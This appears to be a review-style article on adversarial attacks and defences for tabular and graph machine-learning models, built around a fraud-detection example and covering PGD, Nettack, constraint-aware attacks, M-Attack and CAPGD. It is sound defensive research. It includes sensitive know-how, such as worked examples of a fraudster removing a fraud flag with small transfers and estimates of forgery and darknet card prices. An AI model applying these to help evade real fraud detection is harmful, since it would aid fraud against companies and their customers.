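# Adversarial attacks and defences for large, mixed-type and relational data

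## What adversarial learning assumes, and how tables and graphs differ from images

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inputs deliberately changed to make a model fail, and with building models that withstand such changes. Its central concept is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The limits are necessary because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a bus, and the classifier would not be at fault for failing to recognise a cat.

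Adversarial learning is older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce inputs that fool neural networks as well as linear models. They followed the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest.

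A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting its pixels by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explained the effect using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, weights around 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the output moves by 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly.

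Attacks can happen before or after a model is trained. Suppose a payments company uses a model to flag fraudulent accounts. A fraudster might split one large transfer into several small ones to get past the model. This is evasion, which changes the data that a trained model reads. He might instead open accounts a year ahead and use them honestly, so that the company trains its next model on fraudsters' accounts labelled as honest. This is poisoning, which changes the data that a model learns from.

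Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, including its parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the training data but not the model (NIST uses the term more loosely, for anything between white-box and black-box). A black-box attacker knows neither, and at best can submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers who lack the model often train a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the original. Few real fraudsters have white-box access, but researchers study it because it gives the worst case, which defenders usually want to know.

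### The attack as an optimisation problem

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition, which comes from work on images. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$ satisfies

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \ne y.$$

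The budget $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker may change the input, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ sets how that change is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one variable, the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ counts how many variables changed.

Searching for such an input directly is awkward, because a prediction is either right or wrong and gives no hint of which way to move. So the attacker maximises an attack loss instead, a smooth quantity that grows as the model becomes less sure of the right answer. The common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes, the attack is a constrained maximisation:

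$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this inside the training problem. Ordinary training picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the data. Adversarial training picks those that minimise the average loss after the attacker has done his worst to each example:

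$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses. Establishing this guarantee requires finding the maximum, and a search that finds no harmful change may have missed one.

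For images, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). One round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would hurt the model.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
3. Project, meaning that any pixel now further than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range.

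In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Take a pixel of brightness 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.02, and say that brightening hurts the model both times. The first round takes the pixel to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, which is out of bounds, so the projection brings it back to 0.53. (Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier method, the fast gradient sign method, is the special case of one step of size $\epsilon$.)

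PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model which withstands PGD withstands any attack that relies on gradients. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. These results are decent evidence that PGD searches well, but only for images. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising mitigations, but warns that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also takes a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack.

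### From one table to a database

The payments company keeps three tables. The customer table has one row per person, with columns for age, monthly income, employment status and country. This data is mixed-type because age and income are numerical, while employment status and country are categorical, meaning their values are names that can't be added or subtracted. Neural networks need numerical inputs, so categorical columns are often one-hot encoded. If employment status has three possible values, its column becomes three columns, and each row has a 1 in exactly one of them and a 0 in the other two.

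The account table records who owns each account, and the transfer table records a sender, a receiver, an amount and a time. Together they form a relational database. Each row has a primary key, an identifier that no other row in its table shares, and can hold foreign keys, each of which points to the primary key of a row in another table (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Relational Deep Learning*). For example, an account row holds its owner's customer number as a foreign key, and a transfer row holds the account numbers of the sender and receiver.

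A database of this kind can be treated as a heterogeneous graph in which every row is a node and every foreign key is an edge, giving three types of node (customers, accounts, transfers) and several types of edge. Such graphs can be large. The 7 databases in RelBench, a benchmark that Dwivedi and colleagues survey, range from about 74,000 rows to 41 million, and a separate financial database on their list has about 1.09 million rows across 8 tables.

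Much of the research on attacks uses a simpler graph, with one type of node and one type of edge. For the payments company, the nodes would be accounts, and an edge would join any two accounts that have exchanged money. An adjacency matrix $A$ stores the edges, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins accounts $i$ and $j$ and a 0 otherwise, and a second matrix $X$ stores the features of each account. Flipping one entry in $A$ is enough to add a fake transfer to this graph, but adding one to the database requires a new row with an amount, a time and two account numbers that exist.

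### One round of message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, layer by layer. Each layer is one round of message passing. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give several versions, of which the plainest takes an average:

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\big(W \cdot \text{mean}(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\})\big).$$

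Here $h_v^k$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The initial representation $h_v^0$ is the node's own features.

Suppose each account has one feature, a risk score between 0 and 1 that the company computes from the owner's customer record. Let $W = 1$, and let $\sigma$ leave positive numbers unchanged. Account A has a score of 0.9 and has exchanged money with B (0.3) and C (0.6). After one round, A's value is $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6$. The company flags any account with a value above 0.5, so it flags A.

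Now suppose A's owner sends one euro each to D and E, two innocent accounts with scores of 0. A's value becomes $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.36$ and the flag disappears, although nothing in A's own record has changed. The fraudster could instead leave A's transfers alone, hijack C and alter its owner's record until C's score is 0, which lowers A's value to $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.4$. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) calls this second kind an influencer attack and also uses hijacked accounts as its example.

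A second round would average these averages, so A's value would then depend on accounts two transfers away. In experiments by Zügner and colleagues, a few changes were enough to cut GNNs' accuracy significantly. This wasn't obvious beforehand. As they point out, a prediction that depends on many nodes might be harder to change than one that depends on a single record, or one manipulated node might affect the predictions for many others.

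The constrained maximisation carries over to graphs with new symbols. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write an attack on the edges as

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,:\,\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 < \Delta} L(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X)),$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the altered adjacency matrix and the budget $\Delta$ limits how many entries the attacker may flip. A local attack aims at one node's prediction. A global attack aims at many nodes, which all share the one budget, so the attacker has to decide which of them are worth the edges.

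### Whether the test nodes are already in the training graph

Test images are normally new to the model, but a graph model may have seen its test nodes during training. In transductive learning, the model trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes but not their labels. This is the setting when the company has investigated some of its accounts and wants to classify the rest. In inductive learning, the test nodes appear after training, like the accounts that customers will open next month.

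This blurs the line between evasion and poisoning. If the company trains on the same graph that it wants to classify, a fake transfer made beforehand alters both the data the model learns from and the data it judges. Zügner and colleagues conclude that a realistic attack in the transductive setting has to reckon with retraining. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both cases with one formula, which for a single graph comes to

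$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} L(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G}), y) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(f_\theta(G'), y).$$

$\Phi(G)$ is the set of permitted alterations of the graph $G$. The attack is evasion if the training graph $G'$ is the clean graph, and poisoning if $G'$ is the altered graph $\hat{G}$. Poisoning is a harder problem because every change the attacker considers also changes the model.

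The transductive setting can also make a worthless defence look perfect. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, prove this by modifying an arbitrary GNN to store the clean training graph and use it in place of any graph it is later asked to classify. Evasion attacks then have no effect, and accuracy on the clean graph is unchanged. Memorising the graph doesn't help in the inductive setting, where the test nodes, such as new customers' accounts, don't exist yet at training time. Gosch and colleagues also argue that resisting evasion matters mainly where the data can change for innocent reasons too, since otherwise the model wouldn't need to look at the new graph.

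### Four assumptions that hold for images

The methods above came from images and lean on four properties that images have.

**Inputs are continuous.** PGD changes each variable in small steps, but some variables have no values in between, such as whether a customer is unemployed or whether two accounts have exchanged money. This affects attacks in practice. In tests for *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tables, most methods changed the numerical columns and largely ignored the categorical ones, though PGD was the exception.

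Adversarial learning assumes that **a small norm means a plausible change**, but this may not hold for tables. Switching a loan applicant from employed to unemployed is the smallest possible change in the $\ell_0$ norm, as Dyrmishi and colleagues note, but it describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse. People can judge by eye whether a change to an image is small. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that tables have no such intuitive measure of similarity, and a changed record must also obey the table's rules.

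**Examples are independent.** Altering one photograph does not change the model's predictions for other photographs. But if D has no other neighbours, A's one-euro transfer to D also raises D's score from 0 to $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$, just below the threshold for a flag.

**All the input variables fit in memory.** An attack that treats every possible edge as a variable has to store a number for each pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues put the memory needed at around 20 GB for PubMed, a graph of only 19,717 nodes. At the same rate, a payments company with a million accounts would need about 50 TB.

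## Deciding which changes an attacker can make

An attack is only as realistic as the set of changes it searches. This feasible set contains every altered input that obeys the rules of the data and stays within the attacker's budget. For a record $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ satisfies every rule in } T \text{ and } c(x, x') \le B\},$$

where $T$ is the list of rules, $c$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and $B$ is the budget. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, define the attacker's problem in this way: he looks for a member of the set that the model gets wrong. If the set is too large, the attack will find records that no fraudster could create, and the model will look weaker than it is. If the set is too small, it will leave out real attacks and the model will look safer than it is.

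For images, $T$ is almost empty, since any pixel can take any brightness between 0 and 255. Tables need more rules.

### Rules for a table

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. Mutability constraints name the columns that the attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth that a payments company has checked against a passport. Structural constraints fix the type and range of each column. For example, age must be a whole number between 0 and 120, and exactly one of the three one-hot columns for employment status must hold a 1. Between-column constraints specify how the values in different columns must relate. If a table has columns for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, an attacker who raises the card debt has to raise the total by the same amount.

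Constraints between columns are the easiest to miss because each value can look fine by itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of an altered web page record in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, a combination that no real page can have.

A denial constraint is a general way to write such rules. It lists conditions that can't all hold at once for any two rows of a table. Suppose the customer table also recorded the currency of each customer's income. Two customers from the same country should then have the same currency:

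$$\forall x, x':\; \neg\,(x_{\text{country}} = x'_{\text{country}} \;\wedge\; x_{\text{currency}} \ne x'_{\text{currency}}).$$

A fraudster who changes his country from France to Poland breaks this rule, because the other Polish customers have incomes in złoty and his is still in euros, so he has to change both columns. The conditions can also use $<$, $>$, $\le$ and $\ge$ for numerical columns. Replacing $x'$ with constants gives rules about a single row, like the one about links.

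Real data often breaks sensible rules. A customer who lives in France and works in Geneva may earn Swiss francs. A hard constraint has to hold for every row, so this one customer would be enough to rule it out, whereas a soft constraint tolerates a small share of violations. Ben-Tov and colleagues use soft constraints, which CaFA mines from the data automatically. (Foreign keys, which link several tables, bring further rules.)

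Researchers enforce these rules unevenly. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 enforced structural constraints, 33 mutability constraints and 28 between-column constraints. Only 13 enforced all three. Some of the others may have used data too simple to need all three, but the reviewers could not tell how many. Fourteen studies wrote their between-column rules by hand and five extracted them from data. Thirteen relied on implicit enforcement, mostly by generating altered records with a model trained on real records. This seems risky, because the review cites a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

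### An attack that ignored the rules

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show how much the rules can matter. They attacked a decision-tree model that classifies network traffic, using 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical columns. One of their attacks, HopSkipJump, comes from image research and needs only the model's predicted labels. It changed 81.8% of the predictions, but did so by putting values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for connection state, which can only hold 0 or 1.

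They then tried two corrections. When they discounted records that were invalid and far from the originals, the 81.8% fell to 0.12%. They also tried repairing each record after the attack instead, by rounding whole-number columns and keeping only the largest value in each one-hot group. With this repair, HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of the predictions. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2%.

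The raw result came from impossible records, but the discounted result was even more misleading because it made a fragile model look almost invulnerable. On the 100-point robustness score that Silva and colleagues propose, the model's worst-case score was 73 with the original image attacks and 13 with attacks that respected the table's structure. This test used one model with four input columns, and its rules did not cover dependencies between columns, but it still shows that discarding invalid results is no substitute for searching among valid ones.

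### Measuring a change to a mixed-type record

The feasible set also depends on the attacker's budget. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 of the 53 studies used an $\ell_p$ norm as an attack objective, but these norms work badly when a record contains categorical values.

Take a customer who is employed and earns €3,000 a month. The company scales every numerical column to run from 0 to 1, with €10,000 as the highest income. If the customer becomes unemployed, the one-hot columns change from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0,1,0)$, and the Euclidean distance is

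$$\sqrt{(1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 + (0-0)^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can't change any category, but he can raise the income by half its range, to €8,000. If the company raises the budget to 1.42 so that he can swap one category, that budget also lets him move two numerical columns across their entire range, enough to turn the youngest customer with no income into the oldest customer with the highest income. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes this dilemma. Shrinking the one-hot columns lets the attacker swap a category within a smaller budget, but then somebody has to decide how many euros of income count as much as losing a job.

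Separate budgets for categorical and numerical columns avoid that decision. The company could permit, for example, one category swap and a 10% change in each numerical column. Silva and colleagues also measure the two types of change separately, but they add the distances and compare the total with one threshold. Each category swap adds 2 to the distance, and the threshold is 2 for every categorical column plus a small amount for the numerical ones. A record can therefore have all its categories replaced and still count as close to the original.

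Another option is to count changed columns, treating each one-hot group as a single column. This counts a category swap and a change in income equally, but does not limit how much income can change. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore combine the count with the largest change to any column, after putting the columns on a common scale.

In fraud, money is the most natural unit for measuring an attacker's changes. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) give each change a price and add up the prices in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. For a set of card transactions, they assumed that changing the device type costs \$0.10, changing the email domain \$0.20 and changing the payment card type about \$20, roughly the price of a card on US darknet markets. An attacker with a budget of \$1 can then change the device type and email domain but not the card type,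 even though each change affects only one column. Prices can also depend on direction, since it may be harder to raise a reported income than to lower it.

The budget can depend on what the attack is worth. If a successful fraud brings in $g(x)$ and the fraudster wants a profit of at least $\tau$, he will spend up to

$$B(x) = g(x) - \tau.$$

It makes sense to buy a \$20 card for a \$2,000 fraud but not for a \$15 one.

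The defender has to guess the prices, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough. A model that withstands an attacker who pays \$10 for each change will also withstand one with the same budget who pays \$15. A guess that is too high makes the model look safer than it is, and they say the effects of such mistakes need more study. If nobody can estimate the prices, separate budgets are probably safer.

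### Edge budgets

On a graph, the simplest budget limits the total number of edges that the attacker can add or remove, usually to a small percentage of all edges. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a small percentage can allow large changes. Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, has 5,278 edges, so a budget of 5% allows 263 changes anywhere in the graph. Replacing every neighbour of a paper with four links takes eight changes (four removals and four additions), so the attacker could do this to 32 such papers.

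A degree-relative budget instead limits the changes to each node in proportion to its degree (its number of edges). At 50%, an account that has dealt with 200 others can gain or lose 100 edges, while account A, which has exchanged money only with B and C, can gain or lose one. One change is still enough to remove A's flag, because a one-euro transfer to D gives $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.45$, below the threshold of 0.5. At 20%, A's owner gets 0.4 of a change, which rounds down to none, so A's prediction is safe by definition.

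The choice of percentage matters most for nodes with few edges, which make up most of the nodes in real graphs. For nodes with many edges, a percentage limit can allow too many changes. At 20%, a shop with 10,000 customers could add 2,000 false ones. An attack on many nodes at once probably needs a limit for each node and another for the whole graph.

### Nettack's tests for unnoticeable changes

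Zügner and colleagues worried that limiting the number of changes might not be enough, since a large budget could still produce a graph that looks wrong. Their attack, Nettack, can change only the features of nodes the attacker controls and edges that touch at least one of those nodes. The altered graph also has to pass two tests.

The first concerns degrees. In many real networks these roughly follow a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, so most nodes have few edges and a few nodes have very many. Nettack estimates $\alpha$ for the original graph, for the altered graph and for the two together. It then computes

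$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}}\big) - 2\,\ell_{\text{together}},$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted power law explains the degrees. If one shared law explains them as well as two separate ones, $\Lambda$ is about 0. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

The limit of 0.004 is very strict, because two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. In an ordinary significance test, a statistician would conclude that the two graphs differ only if $\Lambda$ exceeded 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose the stricter limit because someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate many unaltered graphs than miss an altered one.

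The other test applies to features that are either present or absent, such as the words in a paper. Nettack can always remove a word, but it can add one only if the word fits with those already there. Link any two words that have appeared in the same paper, and let $S_u$ be the words in paper $u$. Pick a word from $S_u$ at random, then move at random to one of the words linked to it. The probability of arriving at word $i$ is

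$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words linked to $j$. Nettack can add the word if this probability is more than half the highest value possible for that paper.

Suppose a paper contains "Bayesian", which is linked to 4 words, and "approach", which is linked to 100. A word linked to both has a probability of $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{100}) = 0.13$, and the limit is half that, 0.065. A word linked only to "Bayesian" has a probability of 0.125 and passes, while one linked only to "approach" has a probability of 0.005 and fails. This is sensible, because appearing alongside such a common word is poor evidence that a word belongs in the paper.

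### What an auditor would notice

These tests probably don't capture what a person would notice. Gosch and colleagues give a counterexample for the degree test. If an attacker replaces the edges A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, every node keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ stays at 0. By repeating such swaps, the attacker could rewire the whole graph and still pass. An auditor who saw one-euro transfers to strangers in A's account might well be suspicious, even if the degree distribution of a million accounts had barely changed.

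Statistical tests for tables have a similar limitation. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* proposes measuring how many adversarial examples remain statistically indistinguishable from the original data. This would catch strange combinations of values, but it could miss a salary that a fraudster invented if the amount is ordinary.

Kireev and colleagues argue that imperceptibility may be the wrong requirement for tables. In their example, it isn't obvious whether changing an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. A fraudster cares whether a change is noticeable only if that affects his chances of getting caught. They suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. If reviewers catch a €200 fraud 10% of the time, its expected gain falls by €20. This seems more useful than a general test of what is noticeable, since a company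 can estimate the detection rate from its own reviews.

### Whether an edit may change the right answer

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the attacker's change doesn't alter the true label. Only 6 of the 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues explicitly tried to ensure this. Kireev and colleagues deliberately don't require it, because they consider any feasible, affordable and successful attack a threat, even if the true label changes.

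Gosch and colleagues measured how often edits to a graph change a node's correct class. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into two classes. Nodes had about four edges on average, and edges were more common within a class than between classes. Because they had set the probabilities themselves, they could calculate any node's most likely class from its features and edges, both before and after an attack.

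In one setting, features alone were enough to classify 68% of nodes correctly, and features and edges together were enough for 92%. Adding one edge from a node to a member of the other class changed the most likely class for 9% of nodes. Adding three such edges changed it for 47%, and adding two more edges than the node originally had changed it for 99%. A model that keeps its original prediction after three new edges is therefore wrong for nearly half the nodes.

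They call this over-robustness. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ a reference classifier that gives the right answer, $G$ the original graph and $G'$ the altered one. Both definitions start from a node that the model classifies correctly, so $f(G) = g(G)$. The altered graph is adversarial if

$$g(G') = g(G) \quad\text{and}\quad f(G') \ne g(G),$$

and the model is over-robust if

$$g(G') \ne g(G) \quad\text{and}\quad f(G') = f(G).$$

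When features were less informative and the attack connected each node to the most similar members of the other class, 30.3% of a standard GNN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Model rankings were more dependable than the absolute numbers, since under strong attacks they were consistent whether or not the researchers corrected for over-robustness. On a real citation network, the median prediction for a paper with a single link survived more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant of these predictions were over-robust, but they had no reference classifier to check.

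Whether this matters for fraud depends on what the label describes. A's owner is a fraudster both before and after he sends a euro to D, so the model should keep the flag even if the evidence now suggests an honest customer. The calculation on artificial graphs would count this as over-robust, because it treats the new edges as if they had arisen naturally. But C was honest until the fraudster hijacked it, and a model that still classifies C as honest because of its past is over-robust in a harmful way. Similarly, a loan applicant who loses his job becomes a bigger risk, but inventing a job doesn't reduce his risk. It therefore helps to check whether each permitted edit changes the customer or only the record.

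### A specification for the payments company

The table below specifies an attack on the payments company, with invented prices and limits. A real company would get these from its fraud investigators and, as Kireev and colleagues did, from darknet markets.

| Item | What the attacker can do | Price or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | A's owner wants to remove A's flag, and no other prediction matters to him | He expects €60 from the fraud and wants €10 profit, so his budget is €50 |
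| Timing | He acts after the company has trained its model (evasion) | The model stays fixed |
| Age and country | Nothing, because the company checks identity documents | Fixed |
| Monthly income and employment status | He can report any whole number of euros up to 10,000 and any of the three statuses, but no unemployed customer can report more than €3,000 | €20 per customer for forged documents |
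| Risk score | He cannot edit it, because the company recomputes it from the customer record | No direct changes |
| Existing transfers | He cannot delete them | Fixed |
| New transfers | He can send at least €1 from A to any existing account | The amount sent; at most two new contacts a month, because the company reviews accounts whose contacts more than double |
| Hijacked accounts | He can take over one of A's neighbours and then edit its owner's income and employment status | €40, plus the price of the edits |
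| Knowledge, worst case | He knows the model and all the data (white-box) | No limit on trial runs |
| Knowledge, realistic case | He sees only whether the company has flagged A (black-box) | Five attempts before the company closes the account |

The company can now price the two attacks from the earlier example. Hijacking C and forging documents for its owner would cost €60, which is over budget. Sending €1 to D is within budget and removes the flag, so a fraudster who knew the model would do that instead. If the company ignored transfers below €60 when building its graph, this attack would also be over budget, but the graph would lose every genuine payment below €60.

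## Generating attacks on records with mixed column types

After the payments company decides what a fraudster can change, it still has to find out whether any of those changes fools its model. PGD is good at finding such changes in images, but it has several problems with tables.

Categorical columns have no gradient. Many neural networks for tables represent each category by an embedding, a short list of learned numbers that the network looks up by the category's position. That position changes only in whole steps, so no derivative with respect to it can show whether "unemployed" would increase the model's error more than "employed".

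One-hot columns have gradients, but rounding can undo the attacker's steps. Suppose the attacker may change each column by at most 0.3, and PGD moves a customer's employment status from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). This vector doesn't match any category, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest one, which is the original. More PGD steps wouldn't help, because the first value can't fall below 0.7 and the others can't rise above 0.3.

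Even when a step still changes a record after rounding, the new record often breaks a rule that the data follow. Ben-Tov and colleagues mined rules from data on phishing pages, then ran PGD against a phishing detector without using those rules. Only 3.3% of the altered records followed the rules.

### How image attacks treat categorical columns

*TabAttackBench* measured how many numerical and categorical columns the attacks from image research change. It tested three types of neural network on Adult and COMPAS, two datasets with mostly categorical columns. The fast gradient sign method, its repeated version BIM, and two attacks that look for the smallest harmful change (C&W and DeepFool) altered 72–99% of the numerical columns and 0–1% of the one-hot columns. The benchmark's separate figures for DeepFool are lower, at 40–74% of numerical columns. On a third dataset, Electricity, which has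 seven columns of each kind, the fast gradient sign method and BIM still changed 99% of the numerical columns and none of the one-hot columns.

PGD was the exception, changing about 50% of the one-hot columns on every model. *TabAttackBench* suggests that PGD's projection step is responsible, but PGD's random starting point seems a more likely cause. Most one-hot columns hold a 0. If PGD adds a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each column and then resets negative values to 0, about half of these columns will be above 0 before the first gradient step. BIM is nearly the same but starts from the original record, and it did not change the one-hot columns.

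The benchmark also counts any movement as a change, even a value of 0.1 in the "unemployed" column that rounding would remove. So PGD's 50% probably doesn't mean that it found better categories.

### Replacing a category with probabilities

One remedy is to let the attack search over mixtures of categories and choose a single category only at the end. For example, an employed customer's status can be written as three probabilities, for employed, unemployed and self-employed, which start at (1, 0, 0).

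1. **Gradient update.** Suppose the gradient of the attack loss is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.6), which means that self-employment would hurt the model most. With a step size of 0.5, the three numbers become (0.9, 0.05, 0.3).
2. **Projection.** These add up to 1.25, so they are no longer probabilities. To find the nearest valid set, the attack subtracts the same amount from each number and replaces negative results with 0. Subtracting 0.1 gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), which adds up to 1.
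3. **Repetition.** If the gradient stays the same, the next two rounds give (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6).
4. **Final choice.** The attack picks the most probable category, so the customer becomes self-employed.

An attack that stopped after two rounds would pick "employed" and achieve nothing. It could instead draw categories at random with probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.4) and keep the one that worsens the model's prediction most. Ten draws would include "self-employed" 99.4% of the time.

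The same method works for a network with embeddings. The attack feeds in a weighted average, such as 0.6 times the embedding for "employed" plus 0.4 times the one for "self-employed", and computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to these two weights. No real customer is a mixture, so the model's output for this average may be a poor guide to its output for someone who is entirely self-employed.

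### M-Attack: changing both kinds of column at once

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, used category probabilities to build M-Attack. Earlier attackers could change the numerical columns first and the categories afterwards, but this misses combinations that only work together. M-Attack updates both in every round. With $x_n$ for the numerical columns, $x_c$ for the categorical ones and $\pi$ for the category probabilities, its objective comes to

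$$\max_{x'_n,\,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'_c \sim \pi}\big[L(f(x'_n, x'_c), y)\big] - \alpha\,\text{CE}(\pi, x_c) - \lambda\, D(x', x),$$

where the numerical changes may add up to at most $\epsilon_1$.

The first term is the average attack loss over categories drawn from $\pi$. The second penalises changing many categories. It is the cross-entropy between the probabilities and the original category, so in the example above it rises from 0 to 0.51 when the probability of "employed" falls from 1 to 0.6, and to 0.92 when the probability falls to 0.4.

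The third term, $D$, discourages odd combinations. Xu and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". Each value is common, but the pair is rare. To catch such pairs, M-Attack computes how all the columns vary together in clean data, with each category as a one-hot column, and stores the result in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The penalty is

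$$D(x', x) = (x' - x)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x' - x).$$

A change is cheap if it follows a direction in which real records often differ, and expensive otherwise. (One-hot columns for the same category always add up to 1, so $\Sigma$ has no exact inverse, and M-Attack uses an approximation.)

Xu and colleagues tested M-Attack on card transactions, loan applications and online advertisements. They counted an attack as successful if it fooled the model and got past a detector of unusual records, which was set to reject a tenth of clean records. M-Attack succeeded more often than two-stage attacks on the transactions and advertisements, while every method did well on the loans. They plot the success rates and running times as curves and don't give exact figures in the text. A greedy two-stage attack was faster, but M-Attack's running time didn't grow with the number of categories it could change,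 because it takes a fixed number of gradient steps.

These results are for one small neural network with 64 hidden units. M-Attack also cannot enforce rules, such as requiring a total to equal the sum of its parts. It may avoid totals that are far from the sum, because such records are unusual, but it does not guarantee an exact match.

### CAPGD and CAA: repairing each step, then searching

If the company can write its rules down, the attack can use them directly. An earlier method, CPGD, subtracts a penalty from the attack loss for every broken rule:

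$$L'(x) = L(f(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the list of rules. The penalty is 0 if the record obeys rule $\omega$, and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. For example, the hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address, so a record with a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address could have a penalty of 5.

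CPGD rarely works. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that it takes steps of the wrong size and gets stuck among invalid records. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, for instance when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised $L'$.
- It carries over part of the previous step, which helps it to keep moving through flat regions.
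- It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.
- It repairs the record after every step. If a rule says that one column equals a formula, as with total debt, CAPGD recomputes that column.

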